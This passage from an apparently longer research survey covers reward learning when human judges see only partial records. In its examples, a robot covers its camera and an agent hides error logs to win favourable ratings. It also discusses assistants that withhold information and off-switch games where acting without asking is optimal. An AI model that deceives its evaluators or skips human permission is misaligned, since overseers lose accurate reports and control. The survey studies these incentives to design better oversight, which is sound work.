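| Cover the camera | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.26 | **0.45** |

If the judge expects the robot to clean, it treats a "mess" reading as a camera error. The robot can then avoid the penalty of 0.2 by doing nothing, so the judge is wrong. If the judge expects the robot to do nothing, it is wrong again, because the robot covers its lens. The judge is right only if it expects the robot to cover the lens.

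A judge who expects the lens to be covered never expects a "mess" reading, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the judge should believe after seeing one. The table assumes that the judge treats the reading as bad news and believes what it would imply if the robot had been idle. Covering the lens remains the robot's best response as long as the judge's belief in "clean" after "mess" is below 0.39. If the judge ignored the reading and kept that belief at 0.50, the robot would do better by leaving the lens alone and doing nothing.

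Letting the robot choose at random adds no equilibrium. An earlier section showed that no pair of credits for the two readings makes cleaning the best action, so the robot never cleans. If it sometimes did nothing, the judge would know this from a "mess" reading and give it only 0.11. That would make covering the lens more attractive.

In this equilibrium, the judge believes the office is clean with probability 0.50, and it is clean half the time, so nobody is deceived. An auditor who compared the judge's ratings with the real offices would find no bias. Yet the robot achieves only 0.45, when 0.80 was possible and even doing nothing would have achieved 0.50.

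Removing the option to cover the lens helps, but not completely. The robot then cleans about two-thirds of the time, for a true value of 0.70. It cannot always clean in equilibrium, because a judge who was sure of that would ignore the camera, leaving the robot no reason to clean. If the judge instead committed to a reward of 1 for every "no mess" reading, whatever they believed, the robot would always clean. A judge who draws the right conclusion from each reading can therefore get worse behaviour than one who commits to a simple rule in advance.

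### Signal jamming in economics

Economists have studied the same problem in labour and stock markets. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, describes a manager whose output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output and pay a wage equal to the output they expect. If they are as uncertain about talent as about luck, one extra unit of output raises their estimate of the manager's talent by half a unit, which raises future wages. The manager therefore works harder to look talented. Employers subtract the effort they expect, so their estimate of talent is unbiased. The manager still has to make that effort, because employers would mistake slacking for a lack of talent. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrects some of the mathematics and finds that the results do not change qualitatively.

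In this model, trying to influence the estimate can be useful because effort produces output that employers want. Holmström finds that the incentive can be too strong early in a career, fades as talent becomes known, and is exactly right in a special case. The robot's easiest way to influence the judge, however, produces no such output.

The stock-market version is closer to the covered lens. In Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers can raise this year's profits by secretly giving up a larger amount next year, for example by cutting back on client service. They care about the current share price because they will sell a fraction $f$ of their shares. If the discount rate is $r$ and investors give current profits a weight of $\alpha$ when they forecast future ones, managers keep borrowing from the future until the last unit of extra profit reduces next year's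 profits by

$$\frac{1+r}{1-f}\left(1 + \frac{f\alpha}{r}\right)$$

With $r = 0.10$, $f = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 1.83, although giving up more than 1.10 makes the company less valuable. Investors anticipate the inflated profits and correct for them, so the share price is right. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers did not borrow from the future and investors did not suspect them of it, but managers could then gain by fooling investors.

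Stein adds that managers are least likely to sacrifice investments that company accounts show clearly, such as new factories. Similarly, if the judge could see whether the lens was covered, covering it would score only 0.45, and the robot would behave like one that cannot cover its lens.

### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

A learning algorithm can also allow for the judge's beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose the judge assumes, as before, that the robot did nothing. From the comparisons, the algorithm learns that the judge rates a "no mess" record 0.71 higher than a "mess" record. If it is also given that the probability the judge assigns to "clean" differs by 0.71 between the two records, it can infer that a clean office is worth 1 more than a dirty one. With a correct model of the office, it can then train the robot on the real state, and the robot cleans.

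*When Your AIs Deceive You* determines how much a learner can infer in this way from unlimited comparisons. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be a matrix with a row for each possible record and a column for each possible course of events, where each entry is the probability that the judge assigns to those events after seeing that record. The judge's ratings of the records are then $\mathbf{B}G$, where $G$ is the true return function. Another return function $\tilde G$ fits the same comparisons exactly when

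$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

for some constant $c$ and some $G'$ that is itself a discounted sum of rewards on states. The possible functions $G'$ make up what the paper calls the *ambiguity*. In the language of linear algebra, it is the overlap between the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ and the set of possible return functions. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Otherwise, no amount of data can tell the learner which of the fitting return functions is the true one.

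Unlike the NumPy example from the previous section, the CUDA example is ambiguous, because a successful installation leaves the same record whether or not the agent was set to hide error messages. The comparisons reveal only the average of the rewards for these two cases, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A learner could give an arbitrarily high reward to success with error messages hidden, as long as it gave a correspondingly low reward to success without hiding them.

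The researchers tested the correction on both examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs the learner knew exactly:

| Example | Standard learner | Corrected learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success probability 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Try openly |
| CUDA, success probability 0.1 | Try openly | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, trusting judge | Skip NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
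| NumPy, sceptical judge | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases, while the standard one found it in none. The corrected method failed in one of the two CUDA cases, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes to the remaining ambiguity. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes its success to luck. So only the two NumPy results show what the theory guarantees. The paper also constructs a case in which some return functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than training without the correction.

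The correction improves the agent but does not raise the judge's estimate of its return. When the agent stopped after installing the drivers, the judge underestimated its return by 5.4 on average, because a log with no messages looked like a hidden failure.

### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

Nobody knows a real judge's beliefs exactly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to $\rho$. The constant of proportionality can be large, however, if the judge's beliefs barely distinguish between different return functions.

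For example, suppose the learner overestimates by 0.10 how much the judge's belief in "clean" differs between the two readings. If the true difference is 0.71, the learner infers that a clean office is worth 0.88 more than a dirty one, and the robot still cleans. If the true difference is only 0.05, the learner infers a value of 0.33. Cleaning an office that is dirty half the time then seems to be worth only 0.17, less than the penalty of 0.2, so the robot does nothing.

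A matrix of beliefs about every possible course of events is also far too large to write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes the judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The return is a weighted sum of the features that are actually present, and the judge's rating is the same weighted sum over the features the judge believes are present. If the judge praises a hand that only seems to hold the ball, a learner that knows the judge believes the ball was grasped can credit the praise to grasping instead of to standing in front of the camera.

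The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough across the records to cover every combination of features that can occur. Suppose an owner cares about clean floors and undamaged furniture, but the camera never shows the furniture. The owner's ratings then don't show how much they care about the furniture. Adding a few records that show furniture could fix this, even if they come from another office or a simulation.

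Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a different set of features from the judge's, provided a linear translation turns it into the judge's features and is consistent with the judge's beliefs about each record. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, since researchers already use linear maps to extract human-readable concepts from them. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave testing this to future work.

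The learner's own beliefs can be wrong too. In Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, people's choices follow the beliefs that a correct model would produce from the recorded history, but the learner has to calculate those beliefs with a model it has estimated from data. If the reward has $d$ unknown weights, the learner has $N$ comparisons, and its average belief error is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in the learned reward is at most of the order

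$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. More comparisons shrink only the first term. To halve the second, the learner needs a model that reduces the belief error to a quarter. The constants can grow exponentially with the length of the attempts being compared, so the formula is more useful for showing where the error comes from than for predicting its size.

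The bound also requires belief errors to fade over time, and the condition that guarantees this is strict. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. The condition is

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

For the cleaning robot's uncovered camera, $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so $\kappa_P$ would have to be above 0.68. But when the robot does nothing, a clean office stays clean and a dirty one stays dirty, so $\kappa_P$ is 0. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative for nearly deterministic environments. They analyse only recorded histories, so the bound does not cover an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the learned reward.

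### Asking the agent

The judge could avoid much of this inference by asking the agent what happened. The agent often knows, since it saw the hidden error message or chose to cover the lens. Getting it to truthfully report what it knows is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. *When Your AIs Deceive You* called it unsolved in 2024.

If the agent is rewarded for answers the judge approves of, the original problem returns, because the judge can check only what is visible. The agent can get as much reward for saying what the judge would believe as for saying what the agent itself knows. Reading the answer from the agent's internal state avoids this incentive, but requires translating the agent's concepts into human ones. Another option is to combine many ratings based on partial records, which take less work, with a few based on everything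 that happened, which take more.

### Helpful assistants that withhold information

So far, the agent's training has pushed it towards whatever the judge rewards. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant instead maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it from the human's behaviour. Emmons and colleagues study the case where each sees only part of the environment.

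Sharing the human's goal can remove an assistant's incentive to hide errors. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is switched off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human should not run it. If the assistant switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and the pair earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches logging on even though the log reveals its failures.

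But even a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes withholds observations. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would affect the environment in the same way and earn the same immediate reward, but give the human a more informative signal. They identify three reasons for an aligned assistant to take an observation-interfering action.

The assistant may have private information to pass on. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the human always succeeds.

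This seems to contradict the rule that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering how informative the assistant's whole policy is. A shorter list is less informative if the human doesn't know why versions are missing. But if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, the shorter list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant withholds no information, judged by its whole policy. If a more informative policy is available, the assistant can switch to it, and the human can ignore the extra information and act as before.

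The assistant may also want to learn the human's preferences. In another example, a human chooses between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The human cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor. The assistant, which will later choose a computer for the human, makes one of the two look as if it had graphics chips, so the human's choice reveals the stronger preference. The human and the assistant could have agreed on a code in which picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips", but a human who simply picks the better computer would not use it. The theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the human plays the optimal policy, which includes using the code.

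The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings of a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so the human values that setting at its average, 4. The human is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and so makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The human gets an average of 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 with the summary and (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) / 2 = 3.86 with the manual page. The summary helps because it doesn't reveal when the two settings are close in value.

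The advantage is small and depends on the numbers. If the human were much less reliable, with $\beta = 0.1$, the manual page would be better, at 2.60 against 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove only that for every $\beta$ there is some game in which the assistant should withhold information.

They also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products and an assistant can hide some of them. Each product has one quality that the human sees and another that only the assistant may see. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and the more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice for the human.

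Two-way communication removes the need to interfere for the first two reasons, as long as it takes no time or effort and each side understands the other. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so a human who notices that an assistant has shortened a list cannot tell from this alone whether the assistant is helping or hiding something.

### Waiting for permission

Partial observability also affects whether an assistant should let a human stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human knows everything the robot knows and chooses rationally, waiting is always at least as good as acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that waiting can be worse than acting when the robot has private information, even though the robot and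 the human want the same thing.

In the main example, an assistant has code that should delete some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
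| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible average. The human can then also infer from the wait that the code is modern.

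Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side better information never lowers the best achievable value, but the added information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant of the example, the human can distinguish version 2.0 from earlier versions but not version 1.0 from 1.1, and the best assistant always waits. If the human learns the full version number, the best average rises from 1 to 1.33, but to reach it the assistant must run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send one more message can also make an assistant that always waits almost never wait. If the assistant can send everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

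These results assume that the human understands the assistant's policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals, and prove that better information for this human can lower the value that the pair achieves. Suppose there are three equally likely versions of the operating system, and running the code has these values:

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
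|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Version 2 | 6 | −5 |
| Version 3 | 1 | 5 |

A human who cannot tell versions 1 and 2 apart blocks the code on both, because running it is worth −1 on average across the two, and allows it on version 3. The assistant runs legacy code at once and waits if the code is modern, so the pair earns 2.00 on average. A human who can distinguish all three versions also allows the code on version 2, where it is worth 0.5 on average. But the assistant waits only when the code is modern, and running modern code on version 2 is worth −5. The pair's average falls to 1.17, so the assistant would gain by hiding the version number from the human. If the human realised that waiting meant modern code, they would block it on version 2, and the pair would earn 2.00 again.
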